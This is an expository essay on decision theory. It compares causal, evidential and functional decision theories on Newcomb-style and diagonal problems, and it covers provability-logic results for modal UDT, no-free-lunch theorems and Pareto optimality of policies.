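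Even an agreement to use only causal dependence would leave something to argue about. Sjölander scores a decision theory *d* by asking what an agent would expect to win if an intervention set her theory to *d*. With the usual amounts, the score is

$1,000 × P(she takes both) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(the predictor expects her to take both)),

with both probabilities calculated under that intervention. If the theory entirely determines the prediction, CDT scores $1,000 and EDT scores $1,000,000. If the theory has no causal effect on the prediction, CDT scores exactly $1,000 more than EDT. CDT falls behind as soon as switching to it raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points. This measure is causal throughout, and a one-boxing theory can still win, because the intervention changes the agent's theory and not just her act.

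### What the restriction can establish

Several participants now locate the disagreement in the choice between changing a theory and changing an act. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares it to chess, where checkmate makes someone the winner, but a player who thinks only about that definition will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and thinks FDT's defenders are mostly asking which procedure would be best to run. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests calling the second subject "commitment theory". A person could then say that a hitchhiker was wise to become someone who pays the driver, even though paying is irrational once she is safely in town.

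Yudkowsky and Soares can't accept this division of labour as it stands, because they present FDT as an account of what it is rational to do. To support that claim, they need both a proof that FDT followers do best on a class of problems and the premise that an agent should choose whatever does best by the kind of dependence that defines the class. For each of the three theories, that premise is more or less the theory itself, so such a proof gives no reason to adopt the theory to a reader who doesn't already accept it.

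Without that premise, a fairness restriction can still describe where a theory is optimal and rule out bad excuses. For example, a two-boxer who says that the predictor punishes her for how she reasons is wrong about the mechanism, and her complaint fails on any view about dependence. The restriction can also help someone who is designing an agent, or deciding what kind of person to become, before any predictor examines that agent or person. All three theories agree that she should then take the predictor's response into account, because her choice of procedure will cause it.

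Yudkowsky writes that he can't say he has shown CDT to be irrational. He claims only that a CDT follower who expects to meet predictors, and who doesn't value following CDT for its own sake, will want to decide differently. He imagines one such follower, Reena, who can make binding resolutions. She doesn't know which problems she will face, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in every decision-determined problem, and so turns herself into Gloria.

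Reena's own theory doesn't justify such a general resolution. She makes it because it will cause better predictions, but it can't affect predictions already made. If she follows CDT strictly, she will resolve to take one box from every predictor who hasn't examined her yet, and both boxes from any who already has.

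## Problems built against a given decision procedure

No program can keep Reena's resolution to do whatever Gloria would do in every decision-determined problem. For any program, someone can construct a problem that rewards players only for what they do, and in which a very simple rival gets the best outcome while the program does not. The problem contains a copy of the program and gives the best outcome to players who choose differently from the copy. So even after the policy test excludes the alphabetical predictor and Omicron's sledgehammer, no procedure is best on every problem that remains.

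### Two problems from 2012

In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the forum user drnickbone (2012) gave two examples that target TDT, the predecessor of FDT. In the first, the predictor Omega, who always tells the truth, offers the player the usual two boxes. The first box holds $1,000. Omega explains that before the player came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both. Omega doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

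A TDT player reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem. She and the simulated agent run the same procedure on the same question, so she will get $1,000,000 if she takes only the second box and $1,000 if she takes both. She therefore takes only the second. A CDT follower can use the same reasoning to conclude that the simulated agent took one box, so the second box is full. She takes both and gets $1,001,000. TDT recommends taking one box as long as the first holds less than $1,000,000, so raising the amount in the first box can let a rival win almost twice as much as the TDT player.

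Omega never examines the player. The boxes hold the same money for everyone, and a player's winnings depend only on which boxes she takes. This makes the problem action-determined, so it passes even the test that causal theorists favour. drnickbone contrasts it with "Discrimination", a problem that fails all the tests, in which Omega leaves the second box empty if it detects that the player runs TDT.

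Being unpredictable is the obvious defence against being simulated. Suppose Omega simulated the agent once and put a prize in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't take. An agent who tossed a coin would win half the time, and no other agent could do better, because none could tell how the simulated coin had landed.

drnickbone's second problem gets round this. There are ten boxes, and the player may take one. Omega has worked out how likely a simulated TDT agent is to take each box, and has put $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, the prize goes in the one with the lowest number. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 10%, and a TDT agent therefore has at most a 10% chance of winning. It reaches 10% only by choosing all ten boxes with equal probability. But then they all tie, the prize goes in box 1, and anyone else can work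 this out and take box 1. TDT averages $100,000 and its rivals get $1,000,000 every time. With a thousand boxes, TDT would average $1,000.

Randomising fails here because Omega responds to the agent's probabilities and breaks ties predictably. If it broke ties by lottery, everyone, including the TDT agent, would have a one in ten chance. The post has Omega run "multiple simulations", which must mean enough to determine the probabilities exactly. If Omega only simulated the agent a thousand times and counted its choices, the least popular box would depend on chance, and the rivals couldn't tell which one it was.

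Neither problem depends on anything specific to TDT. Omega could simulate any other program instead. In the ten-box problem, that program would then have at most a 10% chance of winning, while some different program would be certain to win.

### Is the copy a disguised penalty?

One commenter on drnickbone's post thinks the first problem is a slightly hidden version of Discrimination. The commenter imagines TDT-prime, which is identical to TDT except that Omega doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win. Another commenter answers that Omega isn't trying to recognise anybody, and that the result depends on whether TDT-prime can tell that it differs from the simulated program.

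A third commenter imagines two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for the line of code that gives the program's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice finds that the simulated code is exactly her own, so she has to take one box. Bob notices the different name, works out that Alice will take one box, and takes both.

drnickbone sees two difficulties with this escape. Programs that treat a different name as a reason to choose differently might stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. And Omega can always simulate Bob next time. The first difficulty may be solvable, because in a prisoner's dilemma Alice and Bob are in matching positions. Each sees a program just like itself with a different name, so if they describe the situation to themselves in that way, they will reach the same conclusion and cooperate. There is no similar answer to the second.

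The best objection in the thread is that a TDT player doesn't face the same problem as everyone else. Other players know that they are not the simulated agent, but she doesn't, because of what she is rather than anything she decides. Yudkowsky's definition of a fair problem doesn't account for that difference.

However, in a variant of the problem, a CDT player is as likely as a TDT player to face a simulation of her own kind. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads or a TDT agent if it lands tails. As before, Omega fills the second box only if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000, since the box is full only after tails. A CDT player takes both and averages $501,000. (The commenter who describes the variant gives $500,500, which looks like a slip.) TDT players can't do better by taking both boxes, because then the simulated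 agent would take both however the coin landed, and every player would get $1,000. The commenter concludes that these are problems where "the best I can do is not necessarily the best anyone can do".

Another commenter says that CDT still makes a mistake here and happens to lose less by it than TDT does. If CDT agents took one box, both kinds of player would get $1,000,000. CDT's policy therefore costs its own followers $499,000 on average and TDT's followers $500,000. This criticism of CDT as a policy is fair, but TDT still earns less than CDT in a problem that treats both players alike.

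### The recipe as a theorem

Around the start of 2015, researchers restated drnickbone's argument in provability logic, where it becomes a theorem. The restatement also removes an apparent regress. In the original argument, a simulated agent is told that Omega has already simulated an agent, which may seem to require another simulation inside the first, and another inside that.

*A primer on provability logic* explains the language, which is ordinary logic with one extra symbol, □. The formula □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The symbol ¬ means "not", ↔ means "is true exactly when", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. The rules for reasoning in this language are called Gödel-Löb logic, or GL.

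The theorem covers any number of actions and outcomes, but two of each are enough to show how it works:

- *a* is the statement that the player takes action 1. If it is false, she takes action 2.
- *u* is the statement that the player gets the best outcome. If it is false, she gets the second best.
- A decision problem is a formula P(*a*), with a slot for the player's action. It gives the condition for getting the best outcome.
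- A decision theory is a formula T(*u*), with a slot for the outcome. It gives the condition for taking action 1, and *u* may appear in it only inside a □.

The last restriction reflects a difference between predictors and agents. A predictor can run the agent's program to see what it does. If the agent tried to run the whole world, it would have to run itself running the world, and would never finish. But it can read a description of the world and look for proofs about the world.

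When an agent that follows T faces P, its action A and its outcome U have to satisfy A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A). Combining them gives A ↔ T(P(A)), which defines A in terms of itself and so seemed to lead to the regress. But by the fixed-point theorem for GL, such a definition always has a solution if A appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side. A computer program can find the solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent, so there is a definite answer to what T does in P.

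A problem is fair in this setting if GL proves

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*)),

which means that two players who take the same action get the same outcome. The player observes nothing before she acts, so her action is her whole policy, and this is the policy test with the extra demand that its truth be provable.

The problem that defeats T takes a few steps to construct:

1. Let F(*a*, *b*) be ¬(*a* ↔ *b*). It is true when two actions differ.
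2. Use the fixed-point theorem to find a statement B such that B ↔ T(F(B, B)). B will turn out to describe what T does.
3. Let P(*a*) be F(*a*, B), so that a player gets the best outcome if and only if her action differs from the one B describes.
4. P is fair. B no longer has a slot in it, and *a* appears in P only outside boxes, so swapping *a* for any *b* with the same truth value can't change the outcome.
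5. T's action in P is the solution of A ↔ T(F(A, B)). By step 2, B is a solution, and there is only one up to equivalence, so T does what B describes.
6. T's outcome is therefore F(B, B), or ¬(B ↔ B), which is false. T gets the second-best outcome.

| What T does | Outcome of action 1 | Outcome of action 2 | A program that beats T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Second best | Best | Always take action 2 |
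| Action 2 | Best | Second best | Always take action 1 |

The programs in the last column don't reason about anything, so a rock with the same action written on it would do just as well. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* compares agents with a rock, and concludes that no theorem can show that logical decision theory is always rational. A commenter objects to a version that uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The commenter points out that an opponent who would let a rock keep $9, but wouldn't let a reasoning agent do so, is treating them differently because of their algorithms. This objection works against that opponent but not against P, which pays the rock and the reasoning agent by the same rule.

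### What Gloria cannot know

This doesn't contradict the proof that nobody does better than Gloria on decision-determined problems. P has the payoff map that the proof requires, which is one of the two rows in the table, but the proof also requires Gloria to know the map.

Suppose that T was meant to be Gloria. She knows the rule that the best outcome goes to anyone who acts differently from T. To turn this rule into a map from actions to outcomes, she needs to know which row she is in, which depends on what T does. If she concluded that T takes action 1, she would take action 2, and her conclusion would be false. So if her beliefs are accurate, she can know the map only after she chooses, when it is too late to use it.

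Gloria's proof is still valid. For every fair problem, some program chooses as someone who knew the map would, but the theorem shows that no single program does so for all of them. "Gloria" therefore describes how well an agent does in a given problem, rather than naming a program that someone could write and use in every fair problem.

CDT faces the same limit even on action-determined problems, where it should do best. Yudkowsky wrote that no agent can beat a causal one on these problems. But a problem that contains a copy of a CDT agent, and gives a higher payoff for acting differently from the copy, is action-determined, because the copy has already chosen and its choice is the same whoever is playing. Yudkowsky's claim therefore has to be restricted to CDT agents who know what each act would cause. In this problem, a CDT agent knows that only if she knows what the copy chose.

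It is less clear that T has made a mistake. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes between whether another agent would have done better and whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. Another agent would certainly have done better in P. But if T had given a different answer, the copy would have given it too, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. A follower of FDT can say that T chose as well as T could. A causal theorist will say that the copy's answer was already settled and that the other action would have led to a better outcome, as she does about Newcomb's problem.

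### Winners who know more

One natural reply to the theorem is that a rival who beats T by reasoning has thought for longer. She has to work out what T does and then make her own choice, so we should expect her to do better sometimes. Giving T more time won't close the gap if its copy also gets more time. But T might match the rival if it were given the information she has.

This can be proved for modal UDT, the version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in provability logic. UDT is a close relative of FDT. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions in order, searching for a proof that if it takes that action, it will get that outcome. If it finds none, it tries the next-best outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or a default action if it never finds one.

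*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from an earlier theorem that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome on any provably fair problem, as long as someone adds a suitable true axiom to PA. The axiom can be the problem's payoff map. With this axiom, modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search stops there if it hasn't stopped already. If the search stops earlier, modal UDT has proved that some action leads to a certain outcome. It then takes that action and, because all its axioms are true, gets that outcome.

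In the problem built against modal UDT itself, modal UDT never gets the best outcome, because it always acts as its copy does. To prove that action 1 would bring the best outcome, it would therefore have to prove that it won't take action 1. But if it found such a proof, it would take action 1, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The same is true of action 2. So it finds no proof about the best outcome, moves on to the second best, and takes action 1, the first action it considers. A program that always takes action 2 gets a better outcome.

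PA alone can't prove that the search goes this way, but it can if we add the axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. A new version of modal UDT with this axiom can prove that the old version takes action 1. On the problem built against the old version, the new version takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But the new version is a different program and has its own problem, which contains a copy of the new version. Winning that problem requires a stronger axiom.

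*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* then proves a result closer to the reply about knowledge. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove the rival's action and payoff. A comment on the post adds that nobody has to devise an axiom for each case. The statements ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on are all true and get stronger, and for every problem and rival, one far enough along the list is strong enough.

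This result is good evidence that modal UDT's losses on these problems come from missing information, but the optimality is much weaker than its name suggests. Each version of modal UDT uses only the axioms up to some point on the list, and solving the problem built against it requires a later axiom. The result also requires the problem to be provably fair, and a problem whose predictor acts on what she can prove about an agent may not be.

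A program doesn't need more information than modal UDT to beat it. The program that always takes action 2 uses no information about the problem, and wins because action 2 happens to be the right answer. It would do terribly in most other problems, which would count against it if we averaged over the problems an agent is likely to meet. But its lucky win counts as much as any other against the claim that some procedure is best on every fair problem.

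### Giving each rival its own copy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a fairer comparison for their game against a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, a CDT agent, might win. They would therefore compare Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl".

The suggestion works well for drnickbone's first problem, where we only have to change which agent Omega simulates:

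| Omega simulates | TDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, CDT wins by $1,000. In the second row, the players tie, because the simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and so everyone finds the second box empty. If each player instead faces a simulation of herself, TDT gets $1,000,000 and CDT gets $1,000. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because a predictor who simulates whoever is playing is Newcomb's predictor. A causal theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem is an unfair comparison will think this one is unfair too.

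In the ten-box problem, an agent who faces her own copy has at most a one in ten chance of winning, whatever theory she follows. The suggestion therefore removes the rivals' advantage in this problem too. But it doesn't help with the variant in which Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. Swapping the two theories leaves that problem unchanged, and the CDT agent still gets $1,000 more than the TDT agent.

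Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, and that they don't know whether an equivalent always exists. One obstacle is that a payoff map doesn't show which part of the mechanism is a copy of the decision procedure. If T takes action 1, the problem built against T has the same map as an ordinary problem in which action 2 is worth more for a simple reason, such as a bigger prize. Anyone who knows the prizes and takes action 1 in the ordinary problem has clearly chosen badly. So we can't use a condition on the map alone to excuse T's loss in the first problem without also excusing the loss in the ordinary one.

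A problem isn't unfair to a player just because it contains a copy of her, either. A program that always takes action 1, whatever the problem, is a counterexample. In the problem built against it, action 2 always has the higher payoff, and the copy inside makes no difference. Nobody would blame the problem for the program's failure. T's failure is more excusable, because T couldn't have worked out the right answer without changing that answer. An adequate definition of fairness would have to account for what an agent can know, and the payoff(*p*) = *f*(policy(*p*)) condition doesn't.

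### Skalse's two boxes

Philosophers have a version of the same argument that needs neither logic nor a simulation. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) supposes that some theory, XDT, does at least as well as any other in every fair problem. A player can take a transparent box that contains $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The player knows that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 if XDT doesn't.

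| What XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT follower gets | Best rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the last row, an XDT follower who takes the opaque box with probability *p* averages $1,000 × (1 − *p*). She can match the best rival by always taking the transparent box, but XDT does not require this. Tossing a coin does not help, because the opaque box's contents depend on which choices XDT permits, not on which one she makes. If what a theory recommends also depends on the player's prior beliefs, the person who fills the box can take those into account.

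CDT has trouble meeting Skalse's assumption that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. If a CDT follower thinks the opaque box is full with probability *q*, she values it at $2,000 × *q* and prefers it when *q* is above one half. If she works out that CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box must be full, so she prefers that one. If she works out that CDT permits the opaque box, it must be empty, so she prefers the transparent one. Schwarz recommends staying undecided in similar cases, but that isn't stable here. She would be indifferent at *q* = 0.5, but if CDT then permits either box, the opaque box is empty and *q* should be zero. An EDT follower facing the version built against EDT can choose more easily. She knows that the opaque box will be empty if EDT recommends it, so she takes the $1,000, while a rival gets $2,000.

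Skalse points out that the usual complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply here. The problem only requires someone to work out what XDT permits, not to predict the player, and working that out must be possible if XDT is usable at all. The opportunity defence also fails, because everyone faces the same boxes and each act has the same effects for everyone.

XDT's defenders might still say that its followers and their rivals face different problems, because they know different things. Skalse distinguishes three ways two situations can be equivalent. Two situations are physically equivalent if the same acts are available and lead to the same results, with the same value. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to everything. An XDT follower and her rival are in physically and experientially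 equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, they disagree about what is likely to be in the opaque box given each choice, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent.

If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the argument against XDT fails. But Skalse notes, as does Weatherson in discussing Wells's problem, that the same standard can rule out comparisons in Newcomb's problem. The weaker requirement that players agree about what is likely given each choice would allow comparisons in Newcomb's problem and still rule them out in Skalse's. A one-boxer who adopts this requirement needs a reason for it other than that it gives the verdicts she wants.

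Another defence is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. But a rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to be wrong either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one already follows, even when the boxes are the same. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two players face different problems.

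The recipe leaves followers of every theory poorer than followers of some rival, but it doesn't make all of them lose money. Suppose that accepting an offer costs $1 if XDT recommends accepting and pays $1 if XDT recommends declining, while declining is free. If XDT recommends declining, its followers miss a dollar that others can collect, but pay nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend declining to followers who know which theory they follow. So a problem like Skalse's can't replace Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer, in which CDT followers pay for a box when they could have kept their money.

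## Weighing environments when every procedure loses in some

Someone who accepts that every procedure loses on some problems may still prefer one that loses rarely, or loses little when it does. To defend that preference, they must decide how much each problem should count. Researchers studying search algorithms faced the same difficulty in the 1990s.

### Equal averages

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that look for the best value of an unknown function. A program picks a point, sees the function's value there, and uses what it has seen so far to pick the next point. They prove that any two such programs have the same average performance over all possible functions, even if one picks points at random.

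Suppose each of three boxes contains either a coin or nothing, and a searcher may open two. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If we weight all eight equally, she can't use what she finds in the first box to predict what is in the other two, so she finds one coin on average however she chooses which two to open.

This doesn't carry straight over to decision theories, because a decision-maker usually knows something about what her options pay. Someone who uses that knowledge to buy the cheaper of two identical tickets will do better than someone who picks at random. But the knowledge is useless if the payments go to followers of a particular theory, whatever they choose. Suppose there are four environments of this kind:

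| Environment | FDT follower gets | CDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pays FDT followers | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pays CDT followers | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Pays nobody | $0 | $0 |

If each environment has a weight of 25%, both theories average $500,000. They tie exactly when the second and third rows have equal weight. With 70% on the first row and 10% on each of the others, both average $800,000. With 30% on the second row, 20% on the third and 25% on each of the others, FDT averages $550,000 and CDT $450,000.

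Igel and Toussaint prove in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the same condition applies to search in general. All search programs tie on every measure of performance if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. (The two middle rows are rearrangements of each other because they have the same two payoffs in a different order.) A distribution chosen at random has zero probability of meeting this condition exactly.

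It doesn't follow that we have a reason to prefer any particular procedure. If we know only that the two middle rows have different weights, we still can't tell which theory does better. Wolpert (2020) makes this point about search algorithms in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* and adds that the algorithms tie again if we compare them over all possible distributions. He denies that the theorems give us a reason to use equal weights, and concludes that anyone who favours an algorithm has to argue for a distribution on which it does well.

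### Problems in mirror-image pairs

The 2026 essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also uses equal weights, but to argue that FDT does better. It scores FDT and CDT on five problems. In Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology, the predictor deceives a simulated agent about which problem it faces. The two problems with hearts in their names pay followers of one theory whatever they do.

| Problem | FDT score | CDT score | FDT's lead |
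|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| CDT <3 | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| FDT <3 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The essay treats Revenge and Apology as mirror images, and the two heart problems as another pair. If the problems in each pair have equal weights, they cancel out, and the comparison depends only on Newcomb's problem, where FDT does better.

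To test this with unequal weights, let *n* be the weight of Newcomb's problem, *c* the total weight of the two problems that favour CDT, and *f* the total weight of the two that favour FDT. FDT's average lead is then

$999,000 × *n* + $1,000,000 × (*f* − *c*).

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, since FDT stays ahead as long as *c* exceeds *f* by less than 0.999 × *n*. But this leaves little room for error if Newcomb's problem has a small weight:

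| Weight of Newcomb's problem | FDT's lead if the other problems cancel | Weights that put CDT ahead | CDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | *c* = 49.98%, *f* = 0.02% | $100 |
| 10% | $99,900 | *c* = 50%, *f* = 40% | $100 |
| 1% | $9,990 | *c* = 50%, *f* = 49% | $10 |

In the last row, moving half a percentage point of weight from the problems that favour FDT to those that favour CDT reverses the ranking. Someone who thinks such problems are far too rare to matter would be in the first row or above it, and hardly needs the cancellation argument. The argument is meant for people who give these problems a lot of weight, but for them a slight imbalance between the two kinds of problem can overturn it.

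Equal weights are also not enough to make two mirror-image problems cancel if the stakes differ. If the problem that favours CDT pays $10,000,000 and the other pays $1,000,000, they cancel only if the second is ten times as likely.

Even if all the other problems cancelled out perfectly, that wouldn't settle the dispute, because a causal theorist doesn't accept average winnings as the way to score the one that is left.

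It is also unclear which problems are mirror images of each other. Newcomb's Revenge comes from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, which pairs it with Newcomb's problem itself. Schwarz asks whether people should commit now to taking one box, in case they ever meet a predictor. He replies that they might just as well meet the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people for being disposed to take both. He finds the two equally far-fetched, and concludes that we can't say which disposition does better without knowing more about the world. If these were the only two problems and had equal weights, FDT followers would average $500,500 and CDT followers $501,000.

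The essay pairs Revenge with Apology instead because both involve deceiving the simulated agent, and Newcomb's problem doesn't. That is a reason to put them in the same category, but problems in the same category can have very different probabilities.

### What would justify equal weights

The best argument for equal weights appeals to ignorance. Someone who has no idea which of two mirror-image problems is more likely can reasonably weight them equally, even if she is sure that their true frequencies differ. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* compares this to dismissing a far-fetched objection to the belief that torture is wrong. The objection is that other people's minds might really be five-dimensional daemons who love being tortured and only pretend to hate it. Nobody takes this possibility into account, and it is no more likely than the possibility that the daemons hate torture and are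 pretending to be people who hate it.

This is convincing for daemons, because we have no evidence about them either way, but we do have evidence about how people treat followers of different decision theories. The essay was a reply to a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that in the actual world academic philosophers will think you silly for adopting FDT, which will make you sad. That is a small theory-punishing problem, and philosophers don't punish people for adopting CDT as commonly. The balance may well be different on the forums where FDT is popular, but we would have to observe how people behave there to find out.

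To defend one-boxing, a commenter on Schwarz's post also appeals to how people behave. The commenter argues that people often decide how much to trust someone by judging her character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. Schwarz answers, much as he does about the twin prisoner's dilemma, that such problems may seem common only because we ignore what people care about besides money. Both arguments now depend on how common such problems are rather than on symmetry.

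Applied consistently, symmetry would also put obviously bad theories on a par with CDT. In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, its author imagines an agent who is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, gets $10. In the mirror image of this problem, the agent is told the truth. If we gave the two problems equal weight, Bad Decision Theory would do as well as CDT. We don't, because we think people usually tell the truth when they describe simple choices. The cancellation argument therefore requires equal weights for pairs of strange problems but unequal weights for honest and dishonest versions of ordinary ones. That combination may be right, but it depends on a judgement about what the world is like.

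One could instead try to derive weights from simplicity. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) objects to equal weights over all functions because nearly all of them are close to random. It proposes more weight for functions that a short computer program can generate, with each extra binary digit in the program roughly halving the weight. But mirror-image problems needn't have programs of the same length. If it takes ten more digits to specify FDT than to specify CDT, a problem that pays only FDT followers gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that pays only CDT followers. A closer match for the CDT-only problem would be one that pays everyone except CDT followers, but if "except" takes even one extra digit, that problem gets about half the weight.

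### The engineer

*On Functional Decision Theory* considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do as well as possible over its lifetime. Suppose someone in the agent's world will punish FDT agents by giving them only bad options, while CDT agents get excellent ones. Schwarz says the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

A commenter replied in 2019 that this can hardly count against FDT. A decision theory can change what an agent chooses but not which theory the agent started with, so no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it.

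Schwarz and the commenter can both be right, because the engineer and the agent face different problems. The agent's problem is theory-punishing, since nothing it chooses will help. But the punishment is an effect of the engineer's act of building the agent. Her problem is therefore action-determined, so even a causal theorist would call it fair, and we can blame her if she builds an FDT agent anyway.

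Equal weights don't help her, because she needs to estimate what her agent will actually meet. Suppose she expects it to meet ten of Newcomb's predictors for every official who fines FDT agents $1,000,000. An FDT agent would get $999,000 more than a CDT agent from each predictor and lose $1,000,000 to the official, so it would end up $8,990,000 ahead. A CDT agent is the better choice only if officials are about as common as predictors, or more common. An agent that looks up FDT's recommendations in a table might do better still. If the official examines only how agents reason, this agent would avoid the fine and still get $1,000,000 from each predictor.

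### Choosing for the problems one expects

The engineer never has to ask whether the official is being fair to her agent. Some decision theorists have argued, in forum discussions of Agent Simulates Predictor, that nobody else should have to ask about fairness either. In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can reliably foresee only the choices of sufficiently simple agents. Two agents with the same policy can get different payoffs if one is too complex to predict reliably, so the problem fails the policy test.

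On this view, a problem's failure to pass the fairness test doesn't excuse a procedure for doing badly on it. Agent Simulates Predictor resembles real bargaining, in which people differ in how well they can read each other, and a procedure might handle the problem well without doing badly elsewhere. Calling it unfair could just be a way to justify not solving it. We should look for the procedure that makes the best trade-offs on the problems that we, or the AI systems we build, can expect to face, rather than define a class of fair problems.

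Defenders of fairness classes reply that the classes have been useful for theory, whether or not engineers use the results, because working out one class led to CDT and working out another led to TDT. Some also suspect that a procedure can do well on Agent Simulates Predictor only by doing badly on other problems. In response, an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then switch to the procedure that suits it. This is a good idea when the agent can tell the problems apart and nobody penalises it for switching. But a switching agent also follows a procedure, so someone can still build a diagonal problem against it.

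The main objection is that choosing this way requires a **prior**, a set of probabilities for the problems the agent might meet. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* accepts this and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who runs into a no-free-lunch theorem needs a prior. But a commenter on the essay doubts that an AI system should assume its prior is accurate, and sees little point in a decision theory that works only if it is.

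Using a prior also means that the preferred theory can vary with the setting. An engineer building an agent for a desert full of perceptive drivers might choose FDT, while one building an agent to place bets at a racecourse might find no difference between FDT and CDT. Wolpert and Macready similarly warn that a search program's success on a few sample problems is little guide to how it will do on others. They suggest that years of work on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced programs that suit the versions researchers care about. Decision theorists have likewise tested their theories on a few famous examples, which may not be typical of the problems anyone will meet.

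Local verdicts are all the engineer needs, but they are less help to someone who wants to know which choices are rational. Most people would say that different actions work out best at the racecourse and in the desert, but would not expect the standard of rational choice to differ between the two.

### Undominated policies

A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, might avoid the need for weights. A policy is **Pareto optimal**, or undominated, over a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This standard should at least rule out foolish policies.

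Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Pareto optimality rules out no policy over the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. In their setting, an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy fixes what the agent does after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

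The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a rival dominates some policy. It does at least as well everywhere and better in at least one environment.
2. Then there is a history that both policies can reach, after which they act differently and future rewards still matter. Take the first one.
3. Construct an environment that produces the observations and rewards in that history and then looks at the agent's next action. If it is the one that the original policy takes, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise it gets 0 at every later step.
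4. The original policy does better than its rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments" because each one favors a particular policy. Unlike a diagonal problem, a buddy environment contains only one history and one action, and no copy of anyone's procedure. It is action-determined, so excluding theory-punishing problems wouldn't change the result.

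A policy of always pressing the left-hand button is undominated, because any policy that ever presses the right-hand button does worse in some environment that rewards pressing the left one at that point. So if a theory's defenders can show only that no rival beats it in every environment, what they have shown is also true of this policy.

The theorem also means that no policy dominates any other over this set of environments. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that FDT may match or beat its rivals on every fair problem, because they require the agent to have accurate beliefs, and such an agent would know which button a buddy environment rewarded and press it. But the theorem shows how much their suggestion depends on that requirement.

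Leike and Hutter were examining AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed. AIXI has unlimited computing power, gives every computable environment some weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. The condition is still necessary, but every other policy also meets it.

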